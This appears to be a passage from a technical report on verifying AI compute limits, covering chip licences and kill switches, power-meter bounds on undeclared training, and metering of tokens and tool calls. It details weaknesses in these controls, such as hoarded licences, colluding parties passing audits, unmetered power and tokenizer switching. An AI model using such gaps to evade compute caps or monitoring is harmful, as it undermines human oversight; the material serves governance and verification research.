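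Some versions of the idea slow the chip down instead of stopping it. Ansari describes one from the research organisation RAND, in which a GPU without a valid licence falls to 1 per cent of its performance. That would make a smuggled chip nearly worthless, but it wouldn't cap total computation. 100,000 unlicensed H100s would work as fast as 1,000 licensed ones for as long as their owner kept them running.

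Petrie gives four reasons for counting cycles instead of operations. Cycles are the closest proxy for the time a chip has been in use, which he considers a simple quantity to regulate. The scheme only has to switch chips on or off, so it doesn't need a finer measure. All AI chips can count cycles. And a chip probably has several clocks, which it could compare to detect tampering.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* attributes a further reason to Petrie, that cycles are an effective proxy for the operations used in training. Petrie's own list does not include this reason, and cycles are only loosely related to operations.

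### From cycles to operations

A cycle count does give a firm upper limit on operations:

operations ≤ clock cycles × the most operations the chip can perform per cycle

An H100 has 132 processors, and the matrix units in each can perform 4,096 FP16 operations per cycle. The whole chip can therefore perform 540,672 operations per cycle, or about 5.4 × 10^20 FLOP in 10^15 cycles. At 1,830 megahertz, those cycles would take about 6.3 days. If the clock slows down, the licence lasts longer, but the upper limit on operations stays the same. A limit in chip-hours doesn't fix the maximum number of operations, because a chip running at a higher clock speed completes more cycles per hour.

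There is no useful lower limit on the operations a licence covers, because a chip that waits for data all week uses up its licence and performs almost none. At 20 per cent utilisation, the average in the clusters that Nvidia reviewed, the example licence would cover about 1.1 × 10^20 FLOP. The upper limit also depends on the number format, since an H100 performs twice as many operations per cycle in FP8 as in FP16. A regulator who doesn't know which format a developer will use has to assume the faster one and set the upper limit at 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

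Suppose the regulator wants to keep one model below 10^24 FLOP and knows that all the licensed chips, and no others, will train it. To guarantee that the model stays below the limit, the regulator could issue no more than about 925 of these licences. A developer who trained in FP16 at 40 per cent utilisation would then run out after about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, a fifth of the limit. If the regulator issued five times as many licences, a developer who used FP8 efficiently could go well over the limit. The regulator could avoid this problem only by measuring utilisation and number format, which would require the operation counters that cycle licences were meant to make unnecessary.

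The licence also has to specify which clock's cycles it limits, since the H100's other processors can run faster than its matrix units. If the meter counted the other processors' cycles, an allowance of 10^15 cycles would last 5.8 days at full speed instead of 6.3, and the matrix units would perform about 8 per cent fewer operations before it ran out. The licence has to specify the chip model too, or at least the regulator has to take it into account. At peak FP16 speed, an H100 performs 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour and a B200 performs 8.1 × 10^18, so a fixed allowance of chip-hours allows more computation with each new generation.

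### Saving up licences

A cycle counter measures use, not calendar time, so an unused licence never expires. Suppose an owner receives a one-week licence for each chip every week but runs the chips only half the time. After a year, the owner would have about 26 unused licences per chip. If the regulator then stopped issuing licences in an emergency, the chips could run for another six months. Each licence is tied to one chip, so the owner could not use the unused licences to make a chip run faster, but could choose when to run all the chips at once.

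In Petrie's design, the allowance already in the meter disappears when the chip loses power, because keeping it would require rewritable memory that the owner cannot tamper with. If the power failed two days into a 6.3-day licence, an honest user would lose more than four days of licensed computing time. Shorter licences would reduce this loss and let a regulator stop chips sooner.

Very short licences may be impractical because a chip has limited space to record which ones it has used. The safest place to record them is in eFuses, which the chip can burn only once. Petrie expects a chip to have perhaps tens or hundreds of spare eFuses. If a chip had 100 and burned one per licence, each licence would need to last at least 18 days to cover five years of constant use.

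Petrie suggests that before issuing new licences, regulators require a signed statement from the chip that it has used its earlier ones. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* proposes a real-time clock instead, so that each licence can have an expiry date. In a third method, the owner requests each licence when it is needed. The chip generates a fresh random number, and the regulator signs a licence that is valid only for that number. This also prevents reuse, and it requires no record of past licences.

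Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, builds this third method into the chip's circuits. The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip is switched on and falls with each operation, not with each clock cycle. An owner could therefore still save an allowance by leaving the chip on but idle, which a cycle counter would prevent. The regulator could limit how much an owner saves by refusing to grant large allowances in advance.

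### A licence for an AI agent

The licence that Chandra and colleagues propose has a different purpose. Petrie's licence controls who may use a chip, whatever the chip is used for, while theirs controls how much a particular AI agent may do in a particular period. The contents differ accordingly:

| Item in the licence | Petrie's design | Chandra and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The chip | Device ID | Not listed |
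| The AI model | Not listed | Model ID |
| The amount | Clock cycles | A budget in FLOP, tokens, running time or tool calls |
| The period | Not listed | Start and end |
| Serial number | Licence ID | Not listed |
| Further rules | Not listed | A policy |

The start and end dates prevent the agent's operator from saving the budget for later, but they require a clock the operator can't change. The model ID requires a way to identify the running program, which the GPU's attestation report doesn't provide. An actual licence would probably also need a device ID, so that an operator can't get ten times the budget by loading it on ten chips, and a serial number, so that they can't load it ten times on one chip.

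Chandra and colleagues divide the system into two loops. The slow loop runs once per period, online and away from the chip. People whom the agent affects pay to support or oppose it, in a currency separate from the compute budget. For each side, the system adds the square roots of the payments and squares the sum, which gives more weight to the number of contributors than to their wealth. In one example, five supporters pay 4 units each and one objector pays 36. The supporters score (2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2)^2 = 100 and the objector scores 36, so the supporters win by 64 although they paid less in total.

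If this margin is large enough and the agent is within its safety limits, the authority signs a licence. The budget rises with the margin up to a fixed safety ceiling. The fast loop then runs on the chip each time the agent uses the model. A guarantee processor enforces the licence by comparing the agent's use with the remaining budget.

The fast loop must work without contacting the authority, so that a network failure doesn't stop the agent. This also means the authority can't withdraw a licence it has issued. If people turn against the agent on the second day of a 30-day period, it may continue for another 28 days or until it uses up its budget. A shorter period would let the authority respond sooner, but people would have to vote more often. Chandra and colleagues exclude agents that could do catastrophic or irreversible harm from this kind of vote.

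### Who holds the signing key

Chandra and colleagues point out that whoever holds the key that signs the licences in effect governs, because a vote has no force if the keyholder ignores it. They suggest giving the key to a regulator or an escrow agent, or dividing it among representatives of the people affected.

CNAS would let either the manufacturer or a regulator renew the licences. Petrie argues against letting the manufacturer do it, because it might approve a licence to avoid bad publicity. But his design still gives the manufacturer a good deal of power, because it signs the firmware that contains the regulator's public key. Anyone with the manufacturer's signing key could release firmware that accepts different licences or needs none.

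Petrie's 2025 design builds the public key into the circuits, where a firmware update can't change it. But if a thief obtains the matching private key, nobody can replace the public key in chips already sold. He suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, so that one theft would affect only some of them. The authority could also lose the private key. If every copy were destroyed, the chips would stop permanently once their allowances ran out, so he recommends encrypted backups in several places.

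Several parties could also share control. Petrie (2024) mentions requiring signatures from, for example, two-thirds of a group of approved regulators. With nine regulators, a thief would need six keys to forge a licence, but any four regulators could stop every chip if they refused or were unable to sign. Ansari rates shared control as speculative, the lowest level on his scale. No prototype exists, and open questions include how to choose the signatories and what should happen when one does not respond.

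Chipmakers have commercial reasons to oppose any such key. In late July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking features in its H20 chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*, the company denied that the chips had any and urged American politicians not to require them. Its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., compared building in a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake.

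Under licensing, a chip stops working if the keyholder withholds a licence, whereas a remote control has to send the chip a signal to stop. Petrie chose licensing because a signal might never reach a chip that someone had hidden and shielded. For an honest owner, the result is much the same, since the keyholder can still stop the chip. Publishing the design would answer Reber's objection to hidden mechanisms, but it would not help a government that does not want its data centres to depend on a foreign keyholder.

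### Three designs for a meter

A licence is only as good as the meter that enforces it. Ansari compares three designs:

| Design | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands of small licence-checking blocks across the chip | An attacker has to defeat many of them | No single sealed boundary protects them |
| One guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure | Easier to protect physically | A single point of failure, and possibly slower data transfers |
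| Existing performance counters, adapted | Lowest cost | Weakest against a determined operator |

In the first, Petrie's 2025 design, each block controls a small but essential part of the chip, such as an adder or a switch that routes data, and disables it when the allowance reaches zero. A block takes about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would add roughly 0.5 per cent to an H100's transistor count. Ansari objects that the blocks are physically exposed. Petrie replies that an attacker would have to alter thousands of tiny circuits on every chip without damaging the logic next to them. This is a good defence against physical attacks, but a design flaw could affect every block at once, so Petrie recommends using several different block designs on each chip.

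Ansari groups these blocks with FLOP meters, but they would not directly measure a chip's FLOP. A block that controls an adder counts additions, and one that controls a switch counts pieces of data. These counts are enough to stop an unlicensed chip, but enforcing a limit in FLOP would require working out how each block's count relates to the whole chip's operations, which might vary by program.

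The guarantee processor is the only one of the three that could also follow operations from chip to chip, and the agent licence relies on it too. Ansari prefers it for international agreements, where the operator may be a hostile state. Petrie's 2024 scheme is closer to the third design, adapted counters, since it uses meters that the chips already have and protects them mainly through firmware. He acknowledges the scheme would be open to physical attack, but thinks attacks would be expensive and hard to repeat on thousands of chips.

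Ansari rates on-chip metering as a whole as "requires R&D", the third of his four levels. Petrie was more optimistic about his simple version, estimating in 2024 that a firmware proof of concept would take three months and that, in the best case, chips could be using it within a year. The estimate may have been technically reasonable, but it depended on a manufacturer wanting to do the work.

Nvidia has since released software that reports how busy its GPUs are and where they are. Customers choose whether to install it, and it cannot disable a chip (Jacobs, *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*). As of November 2026, Sharma knew of no widely documented case in which Nvidia, AMD or Intel had acknowledged remotely disabling chips over an export violation (*'Kill switch'*).

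## Energy: what a power meter says about work done

Operation counters and licence meters sit on a chip that the operator controls, but an electricity meter can sit outside the chip. A verifier could clamp a sensor around an existing server's power cable, seal the sensor, and read it without relying on the chip or its software. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes such sensors among six ways to check compliance. An earlier paper, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), lists energy monitoring as one of 12 methods. An inspector using it compares a data centre's consumption with the level its reported work would suggest.

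AI chips also have built-in power sensors, but the operator's software reads them and could report false values (Gargiulo and Kulp, *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, 2026). The sensors are also slow. According to *PowerSensor3* (2025), Nvidia's chips provide a new reading only about ten times a second.

Energy is a total, measured in joules, and power is a rate, measured in watts, or joules per second. A rule can use either. The *AI Data Center Moratorium*, a US bill from Senator Sanders's office that has not become law, defines an AI data centre partly by a capacity or peak load above 20 megawatts. Like a limit in FLOP/s, this threshold concerns the size of a site, not how much work it does in a year. A cap in joules would limit the total, but it would allow more work as chips became more efficient. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that energy efficiency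 improves by roughly 40 per cent a year, so the same cap would allow about twice as many operations after two years.

### From watts to operations

In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham start from the way a chip uses electricity. Its circuits consist of tiny switches, and each flip of a switch charges or discharges a small capacitance, which takes energy. The power that goes into switching is:

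switching power = α × C × V² × f

C is the total capacitance of the circuits, α is the share of it that switches in each clock cycle, V is the supply voltage and f is the number of cycles per second. If the chip performs N operations per cycle, its operation rate is F = N × f. We can therefore replace f with F ÷ N. Adding P0, the power that the chip uses whether or not it computes, gives:

P = r × F + P0, where r = α × C × V² ÷ N

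Power equals the energy per operation, r, times the operation rate, plus overhead power. A faster clock makes the operations happen sooner but doesn't directly change r. In practice, though, a faster clock usually comes with a higher voltage, which does raise r. Over a day or week, total energy equals the number of operations times the average energy per operation, plus the overhead energy.

The total covers every operation the chip executes, including padding, recomputation and integer arithmetic.

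The verifier has to know r and P0 to calculate the number of operations from the meter reading. Suppose the meter shows 280 watts, of which 80 are overhead. The other 200 watts could power 100 trillion operations per second at 2 picojoules each (a picojoule is a trillionth of a joule), or 200 trillion at 1 picojoule each. After an hour the meter has recorded about a million joules in both cases, but the chip has performed 3.6 × 10^17 operations in the first case and 7.2 × 10^17 in the second. A more accurate meter couldn't distinguish the two cases, because they draw exactly the same power.

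### How much energy an operation takes

Kimpson, Baker and Graham measured the energy per operation on an Nvidia A100 multiplying matrices with 2,048 rows and columns. They tried 60 combinations of numeric format, data values and data location. The cheapest, 8-bit integers that were all zero, took 0.786 picojoules per operation, and the most expensive, in FP32, took 19.5. Most of this range comes from the numeric format:

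| What varies | Highest cost ÷ lowest cost |
|---|---|
| Numeric format, from INT8 to FP32 | 13.5 |
| Data values | 1.88 |
| Data location | 1.04 |
| Supply voltage | About 1.5 (an assumption) |

The three measured factors multiply to 26.5, close to the 24.8-fold difference between the two extremes. The researchers could not set the clock speed, so they estimated the voltage figure by assuming variation of about 10 per cent in either direction.

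Data values affect energy use because switches use energy when they flip. A stream of zeros flips few of a circuit's switches, while a stream of varied numbers flips many. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues, 2022) had already found power differences of up to 67 per cent on an A100 running the same program on matrices of the same size. According to *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), the chip in that test drew 67 per cent more power on random numbers than on a fixed value and ran about 4 per cent slower. Each operation therefore took about 1.7 times as much energy, close to the 1.88 in the newer study. The Olmo-core paper also cites a 2024 study that found differences of nearly 40 per cent, so the size of the effect depends on the test.

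The small effect of data location may be specific to this kind of work. Reading a number from main memory takes about a hundred times as much energy as reading it from memory on the chip, but in a large matrix multiplication the chip uses each number many times after fetching it. Generating text one token at a time requires the chip to fetch far more data per operation, so location probably matters more there.

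The overhead varied too. The A100 drew 62.9 watts before any program had started and 96.2 watts just after heavy work. If the meter can be off by 5 per cent either way, the uncertainty in the overhead is 41.2 watts.

These figures come from laboratory tests of one chip model, using the chip's own energy counter. A meter on the power cable would also measure power conversion losses and perhaps cooling, which would add to the uncertainty.

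### The bound on undeclared work

A chip may have done more work than its operator declares. Kimpson, Baker and Graham calculate a bound on this undeclared work, the largest number of extra operations consistent with the energy reading. They express it as a multiple of the machine's capacity, which is the number of operations it could perform in the declared format at peak speed over the same period. At a bound of 1, the verifier cannot rule out undeclared work equal to the machine's full capacity.

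The bound is the smaller of two limits:

- **Energy.** The verifier must accept any reading that the declared work could honestly have produced. The possible extra work is therefore the uncertainty in the declared work's energy, plus the uncertainty in the overhead, divided by the lowest cost of an extra operation.
- **Time.** Extra operations have to fit into the time that the declared ones leave free.

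More declared work means more uncertainty about energy but less free time. On the A100, the bound is highest when declared FP16 work takes up 42 per cent of the machine's capacity. For one hour, the calculation is:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Capacity in FP16 | 1.12 × 10^18 operations |
| Declared work | 4.7 × 10^17 operations |
| Cost of the declared work | 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules per operation |
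| Uncertainty in its energy | About 514,000 joules |
| Uncertainty in the overhead | About 148,000 joules |
| Lowest cost of an extra operation | 0.51 picojoules |
| Extra operations this energy could pay for | 1.3 × 10^18 |

This bound is 1.16 times the machine's capacity and nearly three times the declared work. It can exceed the machine's capacity because the A100 performs twice as many INT8 operations per second as FP16 operations, and the verifier doesn't know which format undeclared work would use. If the verifier could assume the undeclared work was also FP16, as serious training probably would be, the bound would fall to 0.66 times capacity.

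The 0.51 picojoule figure is lower than the 0.786 in the earlier measurements because it covers only the energy that one more operation adds. The higher figure also includes a share of the energy the chip would have used anyway.

The bound is deliberately pessimistic. It uses the least favourable value of each quantity, and these values may never occur together in a real job. Experiments showed that at least 0.41 machines' worth of extra work can fit within an acceptable reading, so the true worst case for this setup lies between 0.41 and 1.16. But the calculation also favours the verifier by assuming a perfect meter, proof that the declared work really ran, and confirmation that it used the declared format. Without any of these, an energy reading would be even weaker evidence of the work done.

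### What further information adds

With additional information and assumptions, the bound falls to 0.059. Each row of this table keeps everything in the rows above it:

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Bound on undeclared work |
|---|---|
| The format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from repeating it at the same clock speed | 0.34 |
| Any undeclared work resembles one of two tested language-model workloads | 0.071 |
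| The chip was in use throughout | 0.059 |

To find out how much energy the declared work used, the verifier repeats it with the same data on its own hardware. This removes most of the uncertainty about data values, but some uncertainty remains because no two chips are identical. Energy per operation differed by only 2 to 3 per cent between A100s, and Kimpson, Baker and Graham assume a remaining error of 0.05 picojoules per operation. With an error of 0.2 picojoules, which they use to represent hardware from different manufacturers, the bound would be about 0.54 instead of 0.34.

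Repeating the work helps only if the verifier knows the original clock speed, which determines the voltage. Otherwise, the bound stays at about 1. The chip could sign its own clock readings, the data centre could fix the clock speed, or an antenna might pick up the clock's radio emissions. None of these methods is ready for use, so the bounds below the first row can't be used yet.

The fall from 0.34 to 0.071 comes from an assumption about the undeclared work, which no meter can confirm. The figure of 0.51 picojoules came from multiplying zeros, which produces nothing useful. Kimpson, Baker and Graham therefore measured a mostly 8-bit version of one layer of Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, as it processed real text. An operation took at least 2.53 picojoules in the two configurations they tested, so the same unexplained energy could power only a fifth as many operations. They don't claim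 that all useful computation takes this much energy.

The last step assumes that the chip was busy the whole time, which excludes the low overhead of a cold chip and reduces that uncertainty from 41.2 to 31.3 watts. Most of the remaining bound comes from the overhead, and a trusted direct measurement of it would lower the bound to 0.030.

Even a share of 0.059 is a lot of computation on a large cluster. The paper has no version of the formula for many chips, but if the same share applied to 10,000 A100s, the verifier could not rule out 1.6 × 10^22 undeclared operations a day. At that rate, undeclared work could pass the draft treaty's approval threshold of 10^22 FLOP in about 15 hours and reach the prohibited 10^24 in about nine weeks. A verifier could use a power meter to show that most of a cluster's capacity went into declared work, but not to enforce a fixed cap on a single model.

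### Accounting for a whole data centre

Baker and colleagues had already written in 2025 that there is no simple way to work out a chip's rate of computation from physical measurements. They note that utilisation can range from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent. For a data centre, they describe three ways to do compute accounting (checking declared work against total use) with outside sensors:

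| Method | What the sensors provide | What the verifier has to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chip-hours | Which chips were active, and for how long | The utilisation that the declared work achieved |
| Converting energy into operations | Power over time | The number of operations per joule |
| Matching patterns | The pattern of power or data traffic over time | The pattern that the declared work should produce |

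Suppose a developer declares a training run of 10^24 FLOP on H100s, and the meters show 900,000 chip-hours of activity. The run would have taken about 702,000 chip-hours at 40 per cent of peak speed, leaving 22 per cent of the metered hours unexplained, but about 900,000 at 31 per cent. A cautious verifier would assume the chips ran efficiently, but an honest developer with inefficient software could not then account for all its chip-hours. Baker and colleagues suggest estimating the speed achievable in practice and, if necessary, helping the developer reach it.

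To convert energy into operations, the verifier multiplies power by operations per joule and adds up the results over time. Baker and colleagues think small errors may be achievable "for any given workload". The A100 measurements are consistent with this, since the bound falls steeply once the verifier can repeat the declared work under the same conditions. When the workload is unknown, Baker and colleagues expect the meter to give only a set of possible operation counts, such as one for training and another for answering questions. The operator would then have to produce the results of one of the possible workloads.

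Meter placement also matters. A few ordinary electricity meters can cover a whole building, but the verifier then has to subtract the energy used by cooling, CPUs and other equipment, and each subtraction adds error. Measuring each chip separately avoids this, but could require thousands of devices and changes to the servers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Scher and Thiergart, adds that estimates are difficult when a site combines old and new chips, or AI chips and other chips. With either approach, inspectors would need tamper-evident seals and would have to check that no power reached the chips through unmetered cables or generators.

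Meters also help only at sites the verifier knows about. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide that draw more than 0.1 megawatts. Hospitals, supermarkets and cold stores can have similarly steady loads, so electricity records alone would not identify a small AI site.

### What kind of work ran

Some rules depend on the kind of work and not its amount. An agreement might let a data centre answer users' questions but forbid it to train models. Changes in power over time are more informative than total energy for checking such a rule.

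Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the supply cables of one H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings as it ran 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on models that were new to it. Training was recognisable mainly by the step that updates the model's parameters, which is limited by memory speed and draws less power. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) reports about 98 per cent accuracy using the chips' built-in sensors, which depend on the operator's software.

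Both studies used examples to teach a program to recognise training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested an alternative that Scher and Thiergart had proposed. The verifier records only the permitted work and later flags anything that looks different, so it doesn't need examples of prohibited work.

Kimpson used the same kind of probe on one H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. The declared work consisted of reading prompts, generating text and idling. The software computed 25 features of the pattern in each five-second stretch of current and learned their normal range from the declared work alone. Separate recordings of declared work set the threshold for flagging a stretch. An alarm started when the software flagged three of five successive, overlapping stretches.

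The detector flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the stretches that contained training. In a separate day of recordings, it detected all 188 episodes of training within declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for all but about half an hour of that time. It raised none during that half-hour, when the chip was generating text, but the test was too short to rule out a rate as high as six an hour. A data centre with thousands of busy chips would need a much more reliable estimate of the false-alarm rate.

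The result also depends on recording all the permitted work. When Kimpson left prompt reading out of the recordings, the detector flagged all of it as undeclared. A detector based on one day's recordings flagged 29 per cent of text generation on other days. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recordings, spread them over several sessions and regularly test the detector with known examples of training. He tested three activities of one small model, with 168 million parameters. An operator that served many models would have to declare and record far more.

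An alarm means only that the work was undeclared. The detector was in alarm for 99.8 per cent of the time that the chip ran undeclared non-AI programs, so inspectors would still have to find out what had happened. The detector also does not estimate the number of operations, because the probe responds only to changes in current and the software ignores the size of the signal.

A single meter for a whole data centre might also detect training. Chips in a large training run alternate about once a second between calculating and exchanging results, so their combined power use rises and falls. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated this cycle and wrote software that tracks it even when its speed changes. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the software detected at least 96 per cent of five-minute periods with training and wrongly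 flagged 1 per cent of those without it. The meter must take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second.

At that error rate, a site with no large training run would produce about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues reduced this to three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days by combining the evidence from each whole day. But they had no measurements from a real data centre and built their own model of inference. The software also detects any regular cycle of the right length, which could come from processing questions in large batches or from the chips' power management. If an agreement allowed small training runs, the software would flag those too. The verifier would then have to estimate each run's size from total energy, which only weakly limits how large the run could have been.

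## Tokens and tool calls: events counted by software

In the train example, software on the CPU counted the tokens and the tool call. The accelerator could not have counted them, because it only multiplies matrices, and a row of a matrix may stand for a token, a patch of an image or padding.

Chandra and colleagues list tokens and tool calls among the units that hardware can meter, but the hardware can only attest to the program that counts them. A regulator who wants an attested token count therefore has to know what the program counts, where it runs and which events never reach it.

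### From text to tokens

A tokenizer is the program that cuts text into tokens. Each tokenizer has its own fixed vocabulary, so two of them can give different counts for the same text. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) traces every token in a few short exchanges with a language model. The answer "3×128×3=1152" took 13 tokens, one for each character and one to mark the end. A tokenizer that kept up to three digits together would need nine. An 11-word question about the capital of France took 23 tokens, partly because the software adds markers around each message.

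A token cap has to name a tokenizer and its version. Otherwise, a developer could switch to a tokenizer with longer tokens and process more text under the same cap.

A customer without the provider's tokenizer can only estimate a request's token count. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) estimated it from the request's length in bytes. For Anthropic's models, the estimate was too low by a factor of up to 1.88 when requests contained nested tool descriptions. Khan also notes that a provider may change its tokenizer during a session, after which the old estimates no longer apply.

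### Five kinds of token

Tokens also differ in how much work they cause. While a model reads a text, the software can store the intermediate results in a cache. If the next request begins with the same text, the software reuses these results and the chip skips most of the arithmetic for that part. Du and colleagues count five kinds of token separately:

| Count | What it covers |
|---|---|
| New input | Input that the model processes from scratch |
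| Reused input | Input whose results are already in the cache |
| Cache writes | Tokens whose results the software adds to the cache |
| Reasoning | Text the model writes before its answer, often hidden from the user |
| Output | Text the model returns |

The kinds of token overlap. A new input token can also be a cache write, and some services return the reasoning along with the answer. Adding the five counts would count some tokens twice, so the rule must specify how to combine them.

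In an experiment reported in *Agent in a Bottle*, Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents a fixed token budget. They counted an input token as 1, a reused input token as one-tenth and an output token as 2, because the three kinds contribute unequally to the cost of running a model.

The choice of rule matters a lot for agents, because an agent usually sends the model the whole conversation again at every step. Suppose an agent calls a model ten times, the conversation grows by 1,000 tokens before each call, and the model writes 100 tokens each time. The ten calls contain 55,000 input tokens, but 45,000 of these are repeats that the software can take from the cache:

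| Counting rule | Total |
|---|---|
| Every token counts as 1 | 56,000 |
| Reused input doesn't count | 11,000 |
| Weights of Sonthalia and colleagues | 16,500 |

A cap of 50,000 tokens would stop this agent under the first rule and leave it most of its budget under the other two.

The count for a request can also change from one hour to the next, depending on whether the earlier results are still in the cache, which the user usually can't check. Hidden reasoning is even harder to check because the user sees only the answer. According to Khan, several companies bill for hidden reasoning tokens that the customer's output limit doesn't restrict.

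Software between the customer and the provider doesn't solve this problem. Envoy, a widely used program for passing traffic between services, can convert different AI companies' token counts into a common format, in which the input total includes reused tokens and the output total includes reasoning. But Envoy's *AI token usage (proto)* warns that the provider supplies every value and that Envoy doesn't verify any of them.

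### TokenProv

Du and colleagues designed a system called TokenProv to let customers check their token bills. They consider an agent program that decides when to call a model, a broker that forwards each call, and a provider that runs the model. The agent program could cheat by making more calls than the customer allowed, the broker by sending the work to a cheaper model than it bills for, and the provider by reporting too many tokens.

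TokenProv links the records of all three:

1. The customer signs an authorisation. It lists the permitted models and providers and sets limits on tokens, calls, retries and spending.
2. The agent program gives each call a new ID and signs a record of it.
3. The agent program and the broker both sign a handoff for the call.
4. The broker and the provider sign another handoff, which contains a hash of the earlier one. It also contains a hash of the provider's registration, which fixes the model, the tokenizer and the rules for caching, counting and pricing.
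5. After the call, the provider signs a receipt. This contains the call's ID, the five token counts, the charge and a cryptographic commitment to the result.
6. The broker and the agent program sign the total bill and record it in a ledger that nobody can rewrite.
7. An auditor checks that each call the provider accepted has exactly one receipt, and then recalculates the bill.

The one-to-one match prevents a fraud that checking each receipt individually would miss. If a broker replaces one genuine receipt with a copy of another, every receipt on the bill still has a valid signature, but one call appears twice and another is missing. The provider can also send its copy of a handoff directly to the auditor, which would reveal a call that the broker left off the bill.

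The provider's signature shows only that the provider reported these counts. TokenProv allows two ways to show that the counts are correct. With a TEE, an attested program checks the input, cache state, token counts and charge, and then signs them. If part of the work runs outside the TEE, the program also needs a proof that this part is correct. Without a TEE, the provider can use a cryptographic proof of the whole call. The receipt contains a commitment to the call's data, so the provider can't change the data later and can wait to produce the proof until an auditor asks for it.

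The researchers tested TokenProv on Nvidia B300 chips with five models of 1.7 billion to 14 billion parameters. Each request involved eight model calls with 2,048 input tokens each. With signed receipts, the system handled 94.4 to 107.4 per cent as many requests per second as it did without TokenProv. Values above 100 per cent probably reflect variation on the shared GPUs, since nothing in the method would make a model faster. TokenProv added 54 to 66 milliseconds of processing during each request, compared with about 19 seconds for a whole request on the smallest model. It also stored about 140 kilobytes of evidence per request, or roughly 140 gigabytes a day for a service handling a million such requests daily.

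These results are for receipts that the provider only signs. In a separate test of cryptographic proofs, generating one took about 0.15 seconds per call, but the proofs covered the arithmetic of the charge and not the model's work. The TEE test measured only how long it takes to sign a receipt with a protected key on a laptop (0.23 milliseconds longer than with an ordinary key), while the counting ran outside the protected area. Du and colleagues also switched off the reuse of input between calls in the main test. They found that keeping and checking the records adds little overhead, but they didn't measure the overhead of attesting that a token count is right.

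The audit worked well against individual cheats. In 100 simulated attacks, each made up of 16 attempts using false records with valid signatures, the auditor rejected all 1,600 attempts. A system that checked only each record's signature accepted the first attempt every time.

However, the audit passed in all 500 trials in which the agent program and the broker colluded to hide a call, and in all 500 in which the provider joined them and the three supplied consistent records. TokenProv relies on the parties having opposing interests. A provider wants payment for every call, so it will report one that the broker leaves out. A developer under a token cap might itself run the agent program, the broker and the model, and would then have no reason to report a missing call.

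### Draft standards for receipts

Several people have proposed standard formats for such receipts to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. Anyone can submit a draft, and it expires after six months unless somebody renews it.

*Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) is the most relevant paper for attestation. It describes a receipt that a program in a TEE signs after answering one request. The receipt's 16 required fields include hashes of the model, the request, the response and the TEE's attestation report, as well as the request's duration and peak memory use.

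The receipt has no field for tokens or tool calls, and an operator can't add one because a verifier must reject any receipt with an unknown field. Someone who held the request and the response could check them against the hashes and recount the tokens. But Tsyrulnikov notes that the hashed text may differ from the model's input, for instance because the software processed the text first. The response may also leave out hidden reasoning.

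Other parts of the format would make it hard to use for a cap. The receipt covers only the CPU, and the draft leaves GPU attestation to other methods. Each receipt has a sequence number, but the numbering starts again whenever the program restarts, and a verifier may not reject a receipt because an earlier number is missing. A regulator who received receipts 1 to 50 and 52 to 100 could not conclude that the developer had hidden receipt 51.

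Other drafts come closer to a usage record. The IETF draft *Verifiable Usage Accounting for Internet of Agents* (2026) describes "metering profiles" for agents that use one another's services across several companies. *Verifiable Agent Conversations* defines a signed record with separate entries for tool calls, their results, the model's reasoning and token usage. *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)* (xkumakichi, 2026) proposes a short receipt for tool calls alone, which records the caller, the tool, whether the call succeeded and how long it took.

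A format for recording a count doesn't make the count reliable. *AI Attestation Receipts* (2026), another draft, doesn't use a TEE despite its title. It acknowledges that the key inside its receipt shows only that nobody has altered the contents, not who issued the receipt.

### Where to count tool calls

A tool call passes through several programs, and each can keep a count:

| Where the counter is | What it can count | What it misses |
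|---|---|---|
| The agent program | Calls it carries out for the model | Calls by any other agent program |
| A gateway between agents and tools | All requests that pass through it | Requests by another route, and further work by the tool |
| A sandbox, a closed environment for running code | Programs, file access and network connections inside it | Work on other machines |

The three counts can differ widely for the same action. Suppose an agent writes a script that downloads 1,000 web pages and asks to run it. The agent program and the gateway each record one call, but the sandbox can record 1,000 network connections because the script runs inside it. A limit of 100 tool calls would allow or forbid the script depending on which count the regulator uses.

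Even when calls are counted at only one place, somebody has to define a call. If a request fails and the software retries it three times, that may count as one call or four. Du and colleagues treat every retry of a model call as a new call with its own ID, which makes the count clear but means that retries caused by server failures also use up the allowance.

A gateway can be hard for an agent to avoid. In *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), the gateway's operator holds the passwords for all the tools, so the agent cannot contact a tool directly. This doesn't restrict the operator, who could give the same passwords to a second agent on another server. Some AI companies also run tools such as web search on their own computers and return only the finished answer. The customer's gateway then records the model request but not the tool calls.

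### What one call can do

A tool call may read one line of a file or start a computation that lasts all day. Both add one to the count.

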